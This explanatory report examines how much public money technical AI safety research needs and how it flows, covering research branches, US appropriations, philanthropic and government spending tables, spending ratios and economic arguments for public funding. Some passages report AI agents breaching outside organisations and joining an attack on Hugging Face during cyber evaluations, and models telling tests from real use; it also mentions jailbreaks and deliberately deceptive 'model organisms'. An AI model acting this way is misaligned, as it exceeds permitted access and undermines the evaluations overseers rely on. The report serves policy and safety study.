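# Public funding of technical AI safety research: how much is needed and how it can be allocated

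## What counts as technical AI safety research, and who pays for it?

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work meant to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Researchers do this work at AI companies, universities, non-profit organisations and government laboratories. The companies that build the most advanced systems, philanthropic donors and governments pay for it. Public funding means money from governments or from bodies they finance, whether an agency spends it on its own staff or gives it to outside researchers. How much public funding the field needs and how to distribute it are open questions, partly because people disagree about which work belongs to the field.

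### Four branches of the field

Alignment research tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In one of its main methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and researchers then train the model to give more answers of the kind people preferred. A known weakness of RLHF is that people find it harder to judge answers they do not fully understand, which happens more as systems improve. Researchers are therefore trying additions such as having two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge.

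Interpretability researchers try to learn what information an AI system relies on and how it arrives at an answer. A modern AI system consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which an automated training process sets. Researchers try to translate these numbers into concepts that people can understand.

Robustness research studies how a system performs at its worst, on inputs its developers did not expect. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in ordinary conversation may comply when someone words it unusually, a technique called a jailbreak. Robustness researchers look for such failures and for ways to train models to avoid them.

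Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test what an AI system could do if people misused it or lost control of it, for example whether it could carry out a cyberattack. Companies use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what protections. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review to which over 100 experts contributed, describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

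These branches cover most of the safety research that the leading companies publish. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They placed 31 under improving human feedback (a large part of alignment), 19 under interpretability, 10 under robustness and 9 under safety evaluations. The other 11 covered smaller topics, such as making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge.

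### Where the edges lie

Technical AI safety research does not include policy research. It covers working out how to detect a jailbreak, for example, but not drafting the rule that requires companies to run the detector. Delaney and colleagues use the term "technical AI governance" for work between the two, which applies technical tools to policy goals, such as making a high-risk model harder to steal. They left this work out of their count, along with work that protects the world around AI systems, such as better cyber defences. Including both would make the count larger, so a spending total means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

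The line between safety and capabilities research (work that makes AI systems able to do more) is harder to draw. The standard example is RLHF, which researchers first developed as a safety technique but which also made models more likely to give the helpful responses that paying customers want. A company's spending on RLHF could defensibly be counted as either safety or product development, and the two choices would give very different totals. Delaney and colleagues concede that no clear boundary exists and that some work is both. This problem, usually called capability spillover, matters to a public funder because money meant to make AI safer can also speed up the development of the systems that caused the worry.

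### What each payer can and cannot easily fund

AI companies are in the best position to do much of this research, since they have the models and the computing power to run experiments on them. Delaney and colleagues give three commercial reasons for companies to fund it: a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff, regulators may demand the work, and some of it makes the product more useful. They expect companies to do little where none of these reasons applies strongly, and they single out three neglected topics. The first is "model organisms" of misalignment, simple AI systems that researchers deliberately build to deceive or otherwise misbehave, to test whether a safety technique works on them. The second is what happens when many AI systems interact. The third is safety by design, for instance systems that come with a formal proof about their behaviour. Together these topics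 accounted for 3 of the 80 papers.

That is evidence of a gap, but not strong evidence. A count of papers misses the safety work that companies have good reasons to keep unpublished, such as to avoid showing attackers how to defeat a safeguard or giving competitors a useful method. The forecast of what companies will do next also omits the values of the people who run them, although large-scale AI risk was among the founders' main motives at all three companies. The analysis excludes these values because it is unclear how they shape research priorities, and because profit may matter more as the stakes rise.

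Philanthropies answer to their donors rather than to customers or voters, so they can pay for work before it is profitable or respectable, including long shots. Delaney and colleagues argue that funders should often back projects that will probably fail but would matter enormously if they succeeded. Foundations also help define the field. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, wrote one of the research agendas on which the categories above are based. Foundations have more difficulty providing computing power and access to models. Training one of the most computing-intensive models costs tens of millions of dollars, and a grant does not entitle anyone to examine a model that a company has not released.

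Governments can pay for work that has no customer, as long as legislators keep funding it, and they have classified knowledge about weapons that companies and foundations mostly lack. The US body that tests advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and its acronym became CAISSI when it was renamed again in autumn 2026. The House Science Committee's version of a bill, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would give the centre a basis in law and let it test AI systems for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in classified settings where appropriate.

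The same bill also shows the weaknesses of government. The centre could hire at most 15 technical experts outside the ordinary civil-service rules, and could pay none of them more than the Vice President's salary. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to remove the limit on numbers but then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Testing would also depend on voluntary agreements with the companies, which has been the normal arrangement so far. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all lacked regulatory powers. They need a company's permission to inspect its models, although a government could in principle compel access.

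### From a law to a laboratory

Public money goes through more steps to reach a researcher than company or foundation money does. In the United States, the process involves two separate decisions that news reports often treat as one.

A federal programme usually starts with an authorisation, a law that permits it to exist and often caps its budget but provides no money. The money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that lets an agency commit funds for stated purposes, usually for one fiscal year (the federal fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends). Congress may appropriate less than it authorised, or nothing, even where the authorising law specifies "not less than" a given sum, according to *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a guide for members of Congress.

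The gap between what Congress authorises and what it appropriates can be very wide. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, had an authorisation of $17.8 billion for fiscal 2026, while the President requested $3.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The final appropriation was $8.8 billion, about half the authorised sum, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Appropriations also fell short of the rising NSF budgets that Congress authorised for fiscal 2003 to 2013.

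An authorised figure provides no cash, but it can limit later appropriations. When a law sets a ceiling, House rules treat any appropriation above it as unauthorised, and a single member can object and have the item struck out, unless the House has waived the rule. This helps to explain why Obernolte cared about the figure. His bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre. He called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right amount.

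Congress can also appropriate money without a specific authorisation, because the requirement to authorise spending first comes from the House and Senate's own rules, not the Constitution. CAISI, for example, has received federal money, though FedScoop notes that it lacks formal authorisation from Congress.

The next step is the agency's budget, as CAISI's funding shows. Congress generally appropriates money to accounts in large blocks and gives more detailed instructions in documents that accompany the law. For fiscal 2026, it instructed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million on expanding that work through CAISI, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give CAISI $6 million and still comply.

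Congress sometimes expresses support for research without naming a sum. For example, the Senate committee's report on NSF's 2026 budget backed research on the "transparency, interpretability, and explainability of AI" but reserved no specific amount for it.

The agency then spends its budget in one of three ways:

- **In-house work** pays for the agency's own scientists and equipment.
- **A grant** supports a project that an outside researcher has proposed, and leaves the researcher a good deal of freedom in carrying it out.
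- **A contract** buys a specified piece of work, such as a set of tests, from an outside supplier.

A larger total does not always mean more money for each of these. Congress raised NIST's main research account by $392 million in fiscal 2026. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes still fell that year, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, while $405.3 million went to outside projects that Congress had chosen (NIST, 2026).

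The process is also slow. Fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025, but the President did not sign the act that funded NSF and NIST until 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). NSF had no new appropriation for the first six weeks of the year, until the President signed a stopgap law on 12 November that funded it at the previous year's level (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### Annual budgets and headline sums

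Governments often announce funding as a total for several years, and a reader who mistakes that total for a yearly budget can overestimate annual funding by a factor of five or more. CAISI's funding is one example. The totals here are the yearly amount multiplied by the number of years.

| Amount | Fiscal years | Total | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | 2026 | Up to $10 million | Instruction attached to an enacted appropriation |
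| $20 million a year | 2027–2032 | $120 million | Authorisation bill, approved in committee in June 2026 |
| $100 million a year | 2027–2029 | $300 million | Authorisation in a draft bill that FedScoop described |

The committee proposed a ceiling of $120 million over six years. That is $20 million a year, double the centre's annual budget of $10 million. Even that total overstates what could be provided, because another clause of the bill closes the centre five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the centre would close in December 2031, before receiving most of the sixth year's money.

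Comparisons between countries go wrong in the same way. As of October 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million "until 2030" for the UK's institute, $10 million for 2024/2025 for the American one and €46.5 million in set-up funding for the EU's AI Office, which regulates AI as well as testing it. The British sum is a multi-year commitment, the American one covers roughly a year, and the EU's is a one-off. Spread evenly to 2030, the British sum comes to about £15 million a year, which is more than the American figure but far less than ten times as much. The even spread is a guess, and only yearly accounts can show what an institute actually spent.

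CAISI's proposed duties include comparing American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries and supporting US leadership in AI. These tasks are not safety research, so not all of the centre's funding should count as funding for the field.

### Why the question became pressing

Governments had few institutions for AI safety before November 2023, when the UK and the US announced the first AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems and do or fund research on their safety. By October 2024 Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with similar institutions. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into outside systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.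 In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described how about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Concern grew after these disclosures, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and leading AI companies have since agreed to work with independent auditors, who are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Such assessments were already becoming less dependable. Bengio and colleagues had reported in February that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

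## How much is spent on safety, and how does it compare with spending on capabilities?

Philanthropic donors gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give about $1.8 billion in 2026. The British and American AI safety institutes together have about $100 million a year. AI companies do not publish what they spend on safety research. Four large technology companies plan about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres for AI.

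Dividing $725 billion by $1.8 billion gives a ratio of about 400 to 1. Published ratios range from 200 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1, mostly because they cover different things. The table shows the safety spending figures, with sterling converted at $1.35 to the pound.

| Payer | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Staff expectation for all AI grants |
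| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Growth in the first half, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250M | Guess at the AI share of a $1B plan |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Middle of an announced range |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Guess |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20M | Estimate for a new fund |
| Four smaller funders | Under $20M | Under $25M | Mixed |
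| **Philanthropies together** | **About $550M** | **About $1.8B** | Sum of the rows above |
| UK AISI | – | About £66M ($89M) | Press report of its annual budget |
| CAISI | – | Up to $10M | Instruction from Congress, fiscal 2026 |
| AI companies | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | – |

### Adding up grants

The philanthropic figures come from the simpler of the two usual methods, which is to list the funders and add up their grants for the year. Grants often leave a public record, so the method works fairly well for past years. Its biggest weakness is that "AI safety" covers much more than technical research.

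Coefficient Giving's $400 million covers policy work and training programmes as well as research. It is the sum of the public grants from two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general, so it leaves out grants that Coefficient does not publish. Coefficient's 2025 open call for technical safety proposals is a better guide to the technical share. Coefficient expected to award about $40 million through the call, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a survey of who funds research on AI and cyber risk. Coefficient also funds technical work outside that call, so the technical share is more than a tenth, but the totals do not show how much more.

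Other funders have the same problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, allocated about $34 million in 2025, of which about $29 million went to AI and most of the rest to biosecurity. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, is also interested in the welfare of AI systems.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest to classify. It plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, which include life sciences and the economic effects of AI. The $250 million in the table is a guess at what its "AI resilience" programme will receive. That programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so technical safety research may get only a small part of the money.

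The 2026 column also depends on forecasts. The largest is fairly well supported: Coefficient's staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected to direct around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, their main funding partner, and more from other donors. The Longview figure is weaker. Longview advises wealthy donors and publishes a running total of the money it has directed to AI on its website. That total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and doubling the increase gives about $350 million for the year. But the Paris Peace Forum puts the total to June at just over $204 million, perhaps because it checked the website a little earlier, and the same calculation then gives $230 million. These estimates differ by about $120 million, so the second digit of "$1.8 billion" is not reliable.

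Double counting has little effect on the 2026 total. Some funders give money to others, so the same dollar can appear in two rows. Lightcone Commons, for example, got its initial money from Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and Dustin Moskovitz, who is also one of Coefficient's two main donors. But Lightcone and the four smaller funders together account for less than $45 million of the total, so removing all five would lower it by about 2 per cent.

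Adding the budgets of research organisations to the grants that fund them makes double counting much worse. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies the robustness of AI systems, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its backers included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all of which are already in the table. A grant to a technical organisation can also pay for more than technical research. FAR.AI will use some of its money for fellowships, workshops and a new governance division. The $30 million was committed in 2025, but FAR.AI may spend it over several years.

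### How fast the total has grown

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. By 2019, donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, were spending about $40 million a year. Grants for 2024 came to about $111 million, including about $64 million from Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy) and $10 million from the US National Science Foundation. The 2025 figure of $550 million is about five times the 2024 total.

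Some of that increase probably comes from a change in what was counted. The 2024 figure mainly covers research on severe risks from advanced AI, while the 2025 figure includes everything that Coefficient's two funds published. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, up by more than 50 per cent, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That implies an increase of about $350 million. If its AI grants rose from $64 million to $400 million, they accounted for nearly all of that increase. This is possible, but a change of definition explains the numbers at least as well.

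Funding has still grown. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given the field about $330 million in total by 2023, according to the Paris Peace Forum, and Coefficient now expects to give three times as much in a single year. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* attributes the urgency partly to experts who now expect transformative AI sooner, and partly to the rapid growth in AI companies' revenue.

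Good Ventures, the foundation of married couple Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, is expected to supply $1 billion of the $1.8 billion. The field has lost a large donor before. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a research fund that committed about $30 million to AI safety within nine months, and when FTX collapsed in 2022, the fund's grantees suddenly lost their support. According to Coefficient Giving, many grantees would now like Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their money, so a dollar from another funder can in effect bring in another dollar from Good Ventures.

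### Government spending by country

Public spending is harder to add up because governments rarely have a budget line for technical AI safety research. They fund institutes that also do other work, and research programmes in which safety is one of many topics. Most of the entries below come from a Paris Peace Forum survey, which covers AI safety and security from a cyber-risk perspective.

| Government | Programme | Money | What it pays for |
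|---|---|---|---|
| UK | UK AISI | About £66M a year | Testing, in-house research and outside grants |
| US | CAISI | Up to $10M in fiscal 2026 | Testing and measurement, no outside grants |
| US | National Science Foundation safety programme | $10M a year, 2023 and 2024 | University and non-profit research |
| Canada | AI safety institute's research programme | About C$27M in total | AI safety broadly |
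| EU | AI Office | €46.5M, one-off | Setting up a regulator that also tests AI |
| Germany | AI security institute, approved June 2026 | No sum given | Testing, no outside research so far |
| France | National AI evaluation institute (INESIA) | No sum given | Methods for testing and certification |
| Italy | Funding under the 2025 AI law | Up to €1B | Venture capital for AI and cyber companies |
| Japan | AI safety institute | No sum given | Testing, no outside research |

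Only the first three rows contain annual figures. The British one comes from an opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, which also reports that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025. The annual £66 million is better for comparison. Together with CAISI's $10 million, it brings the two institutes' funding to about $100 million a year, or 5 to 6 per cent of what philanthropies may give in 2026. This total excludes public spending by other governments, but most of those in the table either give no figure or spend the money on something else.

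A total of "public money for AI and security" could overstate spending on safety research. It might well include Italy's €1 billion, which is ten times the combined budget of the British and American institutes, but that money goes to companies as venture capital and is not a fund for open research. The safety share of British doctoral funding is also hard to count. In 2022, the national research funder announced £117 million for training centres in AI, with "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of several priority areas. Some of those students will work on safety, but nobody could have known in 2022 how many.

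Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation planned for its programme over two years. Listing the whole programme under government and Open Philanthropy's grants under philanthropy counts that $5 million twice and makes the government's contribution look a third larger than it was.

Ordinary university funding could matter more than any of these programmes. Academics publish a great deal on transparency, robustness and related topics, and governments pay for much of it through general research grants. How much of this work counts as safety research is a matter of judgement. One estimate for 2023 ranged from $220,000, counting only academics close to the field's philanthropic community, to $64 million, counting the wider range of university work. Its best guess was about $1 million, but the range is too wide for that figure to be very informative.

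The European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI in July 2026. The plan promises research support through existing EU programmes, including a first call for research on making models robust against attack. When the Paris Peace Forum wrote, it was still undecided whether independent researchers would get the money.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has almost no private funding, although the country has over 500 billionaires. Chinese charities must register with the state and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. This makes it hard for rich donors to fund independent organisations as Moskovitz and Tallinn do, which leaves the Chinese government to take the lead in funding safety work.

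### Estimating what companies spend

Companies disclose some of their funding for outside safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up an AI Safety Fund in 2023 with over $10 million from its members and several philanthropies. That December, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside safety research. These sums are small compared with the cost of the companies' own safety teams, which the companies do not report separately.

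Outsiders estimate a company's spending on safety by multiplying the number of people on its safety teams by an average salary, then by a factor for other expenses. Taxes and benefits add about 30 per cent to a salary, and office space, travel and computing add more. At two safety non-profits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times wages, so a factor of 2 is a reasonable compromise. In 2023, this method gave about $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

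That estimate is now far out of date. A March 2026 opinion column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, puts the number of people working on safety at AI companies at a few hundred. If there are 300 and their average salary is $500,000 (an assumption used only to illustrate the method), their wages come to $150 million. Multiplying by 1.6 gives a total cost of $240 million, and multiplying by 3.3 gives $495 million. The choice of factor alone roughly doubles the estimate, and the salary and headcount are also uncertain.

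The number of safety staff is also debatable, because work such as RLHF can both make a model safer and improve the product. A narrow count misses engineers who spend part of their time on safety, while a broad one includes people whose work the company would want anyway for commercial reasons.

Computing costs are probably the largest source of error in estimates based on staff numbers. Neither non-profit trains the most advanced models, so their accounts are weak evidence of what safety work costs at a company that does. An experiment on a leading model can use expensive chips that would otherwise serve customers or train the next model. Multiplying salaries by 2, or even 3.3, may miss most of that cost, so these estimates are more likely to be too low than too high.

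Adding $300 million in company spending to the philanthropic total brings it to $2.1 billion and lowers the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending from about 400 to 1 to about 345 to 1. To halve the ratio, companies would have to spend as much on safety as all the philanthropies combined. They might if computing is included, and outsiders cannot rule it out without seeing the companies' accounts.

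### Working out the ratio

The most readily available figure for capabilities is capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...*, 2026). Analysts had earlier expected AI capital spending in the United States to exceed $600 billion that year (Fortune, 2026). The first figure includes everything the four companies build, while the second covers AI across the country, but both suggest annual spending in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

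The table below divides capital spending by several measures of safety spending.

| Capital spending by the four companies | Safety spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $725B, planned for 2026 | $1.8B, philanthropies, expected in 2026 | About 400 to 1 |
| $410B, 2025 | $550M, philanthropies, 2025 | About 750 to 1 |
| $725B, planned for 2026 | $100M, UK and US institutes, one year | About 7,300 to 1 |
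| $725B, planned for 2026 | £27M ($36M), the Alignment Project | About 20,000 to 1 |

The Alignment Project is a grant fund that UK AISI set up with other backers. The first and last rows use the same capabilities figure, but the ratio rises fiftyfold, from 400:1 to 20,000:1, because the last row counts only this fund as safety spending. The last row also compares a one-off fund with a year of investment. Both ratios are calculated correctly, so a campaigner could quote the higher one and a technology company the lower one.

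The capital figure is also too broad. Much of the new equipment will run existing models for customers or provide cloud services to other businesses, and Amazon's spending includes warehouses. Data centres last for years, so the cost of building them covers more than one year's research. Safety researchers also use some of the same chips.

A fairer comparison would use what AI developers spend on research, meaning the staff and computing used to make models more capable. No public total covers all the leading developers using a single definition. If developers' research spending equaled a tenth of the four companies' capital spending, or about $73 billion a year, the ratio would be about 40 to 1, and if it were $18 billion, the ratio would be 10 to 1. Both spending figures are hypothetical, but any plausible figure for research alone would bring the ratio well below 400 to 1.

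The cost of training a single model gives a still narrower comparison. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* puts that cost at $388 million for an expensive recent model (older ones cost tens of millions). Expected philanthropic spending on safety in 2026 would pay for four or five training runs at $388 million each. Safety spending looks quite large by this measure, but the cost of a final training run excludes salaries and the many failed earlier experiments.

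If the capabilities figure counts only research, the safety figure should count only technical research. If, for example, a quarter of the $1.8 billion goes to technical work, the comparison is $73 billion to $450 million, or about 160 to 1. A like-for-like ratio could well fall anywhere between 10 to 1 and several hundred to 1. The range is this wide mostly because nobody has published the developers' research costs or the technical share of the grants.

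### The 400 to 1 and 10,000 to 1 claims

The Paris Peace Forum also gives a ratio of 400 to 1. It divides global investment in AI capabilities, "of the order of hundreds of billions of dollars per year", by philanthropic safety funding of about $200 million. Those inputs actually give a higher ratio, 500 to 1 if investment is $100 billion and 1,500 to 1 if it is $300 billion. The safety figure comes from research covering the years to 2023. Both inputs have grown severalfold since then, and current figures do give 400 to 1, but only by coincidence.

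The more famous claim is that spending on capabilities exceeds spending on safety by 10,000 to 1. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page on AI risk, attributes this ratio to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The page also compares the more than $100 billion that companies are spending to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems that match people across all kinds of tasks) with about $10 million of public-sector safety research, which gives roughly the same ratio.

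The claim is therefore only about public money. The same page estimates all safety research worldwide at $250 million to $400 million, which would make the ratio between 250 to 1 and 400 to 1. The claim was doubtful even for public money, because the page lists $10 million for the American institute alone and $100 million for the British one. The British sum probably covers several years, but adding one year's share would still bring the public total above $10 million.

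In his own written evidence to the US Senate, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) made a more modest comparison. He cited a report that eight organisations had raised $20 billion to develop AGI in the first three months of 2023, which he put at about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget for the same period. The statement does not contain the 10,000 figure.

His $20 billion can be used to test the ratio, though. At 10,000 to 1, safety spending over those three months would have been $2 million. Open Philanthropy alone gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, or $11.5 million a quarter, which makes the ratio about 1,700 to 1. Adding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $30 million for the year and the National Science Foundation's $10 million lowers it to about 930 to 1. Investment in those three months was also probably unusually high, because Microsoft agreed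 to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. So 10,000 to 1 overstated the ratio for all safety spending in 2023 by a factor of about ten. It is roughly right in 2026 if the technology industry's investment is compared only with government spending on safety, since the ratio based on the British and American institutes is about 7,300 to 1.

### What a ratio can say about need

The ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending is good evidence of what the AI industry can afford. One per cent of the four companies' planned capital spending would be $7.25 billion, four times what all the philanthropies may give. The industry has the money to spend more on safety, whatever keeps that spending at its present level.

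Ratios can also show a trend if the definitions stay the same. On the figures above, the ratio of capital spending to philanthropic giving falls from about 750 to 1 in 2025 to about 400 to 1 in 2026, which would mean that safety funding is growing faster than investment in data centres. But the gap in dollars widens from about $409 billion to about $723 billion. The ratio matters more to someone who thinks safety research must keep pace with each new system, while the dollar gap matters more to someone who worries that companies will hire away the researchers and buy up the chips.

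The ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending does not show how much should be spent on safety research. Capabilities work is expensive largely because it needs a huge number of chips, while much safety research needs mainly skilled people and a modest amount of computing. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would be fine if $500 million a year were enough to solve the important safety problems, but even 20 to 1 would leave safety underfunded if they needed $50 billion a year. Finding out how much is needed requires estimating how much harm an extra $100 million of research would prevent.

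A high ratio also doesn't mean that more money would immediately produce more research. Coefficient's staff expected to give away about $1 billion for AI in 2026, but that year they closed an open call for proposals because they had too few people to both run it and look for new projects themselves.

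## Why should public money pay for it?

Economists have argued since the 1950s that private firms fund too little research because they cannot keep all the benefits. Supporters of public funding apply this argument to AI safety. They also argue that AI developers do not bear all the losses from accidents, that researchers paid by developers may not be free to publish unfavorable results, and that independent work depends on a few donors. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) made an early version of the case, arguing that governments should fund research on "means of safely controlling advanced AI systems" as a public good. Researchers were then doing much of this work in their own time or with private money.

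### Rivals can use a published method for free

Arrow (1962) makes the classic economic argument for publicly funding research in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. He argues that research produces information, which costs very little to pass on, so once somebody has discovered something useful, society gains most if everyone can use it for free. But a firm that gives its discoveries away earns nothing from them, so it has little reason to do the research. Arrow cites Richard Nelson's 1959 article "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" as taking a similar view.

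Suppose a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $4 million to each of five AI companies. Together the companies would gain $20 million, so the work is worth doing. But a company that did it alone would spend $10 million to gain $4 million. If it published the method, its four rivals would gain $16 million without paying anything.

The company could try to sell the method, but Arrow explains why that often fails. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. The first buyer can also copy it and pass it on. Patents only partly solve this, because using information tends to reveal it, and employees take what they know to their next job. Arrow gives the example of someone who discovers that a metal resists heat. The discoverer might manage to charge people who use the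 metal, but it is very hard to charge another inventor who reads about it and then tests chemically related metals.

Arrow's other reason is risk, since nobody can predict the results of research and investors tend to avoid uncertain projects. Insurance against failure would not help much, because an insured researcher would have less reason to succeed. The best private solution he finds is a large corporation that runs many small projects, so that profits from the successes cover losses from the failures. The leading AI companies fit that description quite well, so this part of his argument applies less to them than to university groups and small non-profits.

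Some safety research does not need public money, because AI companies already profit from making their products reliable. A bank will not buy a model that invents account balances, so a developer that fixes the problem can win customers even if its rivals later copy the fix. Companies do pay for safety work of this kind, as the history of RLHF shows. But customers only pay to prevent failures that they notice and that affect them. Public money is still needed for research on failures that have not happened yet, or that would mostly hurt people who have never bought the product, because developers have much less commercial reason to study them.

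A second objection is that the five companies in the example could share the cost, each paying $2 million for a method worth $4 million to it. Sharing costs is easier in an industry with a handful of leading developers than in one with thousands of firms. AI companies have already pooled money in the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, though the fund is small and some of its money came from philanthropies. Companies that share costs also have no financial reason to consider benefits to anyone outside the group.

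Some critics distrust the argument because of its origins. Cato Institute (2020) traces it to Francis Bacon in 1605. Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence research during the Second World War, revived it in 1945, when he feared that peace would break up the large group of government-funded scientists he had recruited. Bush clearly had an interest in the conclusion, but that does not make the argument wrong. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American support for computing research, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public funding but finds that the empirical evidence supports the usual view that markets alone pay for too little research.

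### Most of the cost of an accident falls on other people

The second argument would apply even if a developer could keep its discoveries to itself. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a serious AI accident would cause $100 billion of damage, and the developer would bear $10 billion of that through lawsuits and lost business. The chance of such an accident this year is 3 per cent, and the developer can choose from three research projects that would each lower that chance.

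| Project | Cost | Chance of an accident | Gain to the developer | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20M | Falls from 3% to 2% | $100M | $1B |
| B | $100M | Falls from 2% to 1.5% | $50M | $500M |
| C | $600M | Falls from 1.5% to 1% | $50M | $500M |

A project's gain is the reduction in the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage an accident would do, which is $10 billion to the developer and $100 billion to society. The developer pays for project A but not project B, because B would cost it $100 million and save it only $50 million. Society would gain $500 million from B, five times its cost. Project C is not worth its cost to either of them. In this example, the developer does some safety research without public money, and the case for public funding covers only project B.

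One response is to make the developer liable for all the damage. Project B would then be worth $500 million to the developer, which would fund it without help from taxpayers. Liability also gives developers a reason to use safety methods, which research grants cannot do. Even a free method can make a product slower or delay its release, and a developer that bears only a tenth of the damage may decide not to use it.

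But liability has limits. A company cannot pay more than it is worth, so if the developer is worth $30 billion, the other $70 billion of damage has no effect on its decisions. Insurance could cover some of the gap, but Arrow points out that fire insurance makes owners less careful about fires, and insured AI developers could become less careful too. Victims may also struggle to prove which company was responsible, for example if a criminal used several models to plan an attack. And after a large enough catastrophe, compensation would come too late to help much.

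Regulators can act before an accident happens, but they can only require tests that someone has already developed. Regulation and liability also leave Arrow's problem unsolved. If project B also protected four rival developers with the same risks, it would be worth $2.5 billion to society. Full liability would make the developer count the $500 million benefit of reducing its own risks, but not the $2 billion benefit of making its rivals safer.

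The cost of accidents is therefore a better argument for liability than for research grants. It supports public funding mainly for research on methods that many developers would use, and on preventing harms too large for any company to pay for. A government could raise this money with a levy on developers rather than from taxpayers.

### Researchers may not be free to publish bad news

A safety researcher at an AI company might find a serious flaw in a model the company is about to launch. Publishing the result could reduce the company's sales, and the company controls the researcher's job, computing time and access to the model. Managers would not have to forbid such work, because staff can guess which projects will be welcome. An outside researcher who hopes for another grant from the company faces a milder version of this problem. Brundage and Bryson suggested that research on the effects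 of commercial AI might benefit from "more neutral funding directly accountable to voters".

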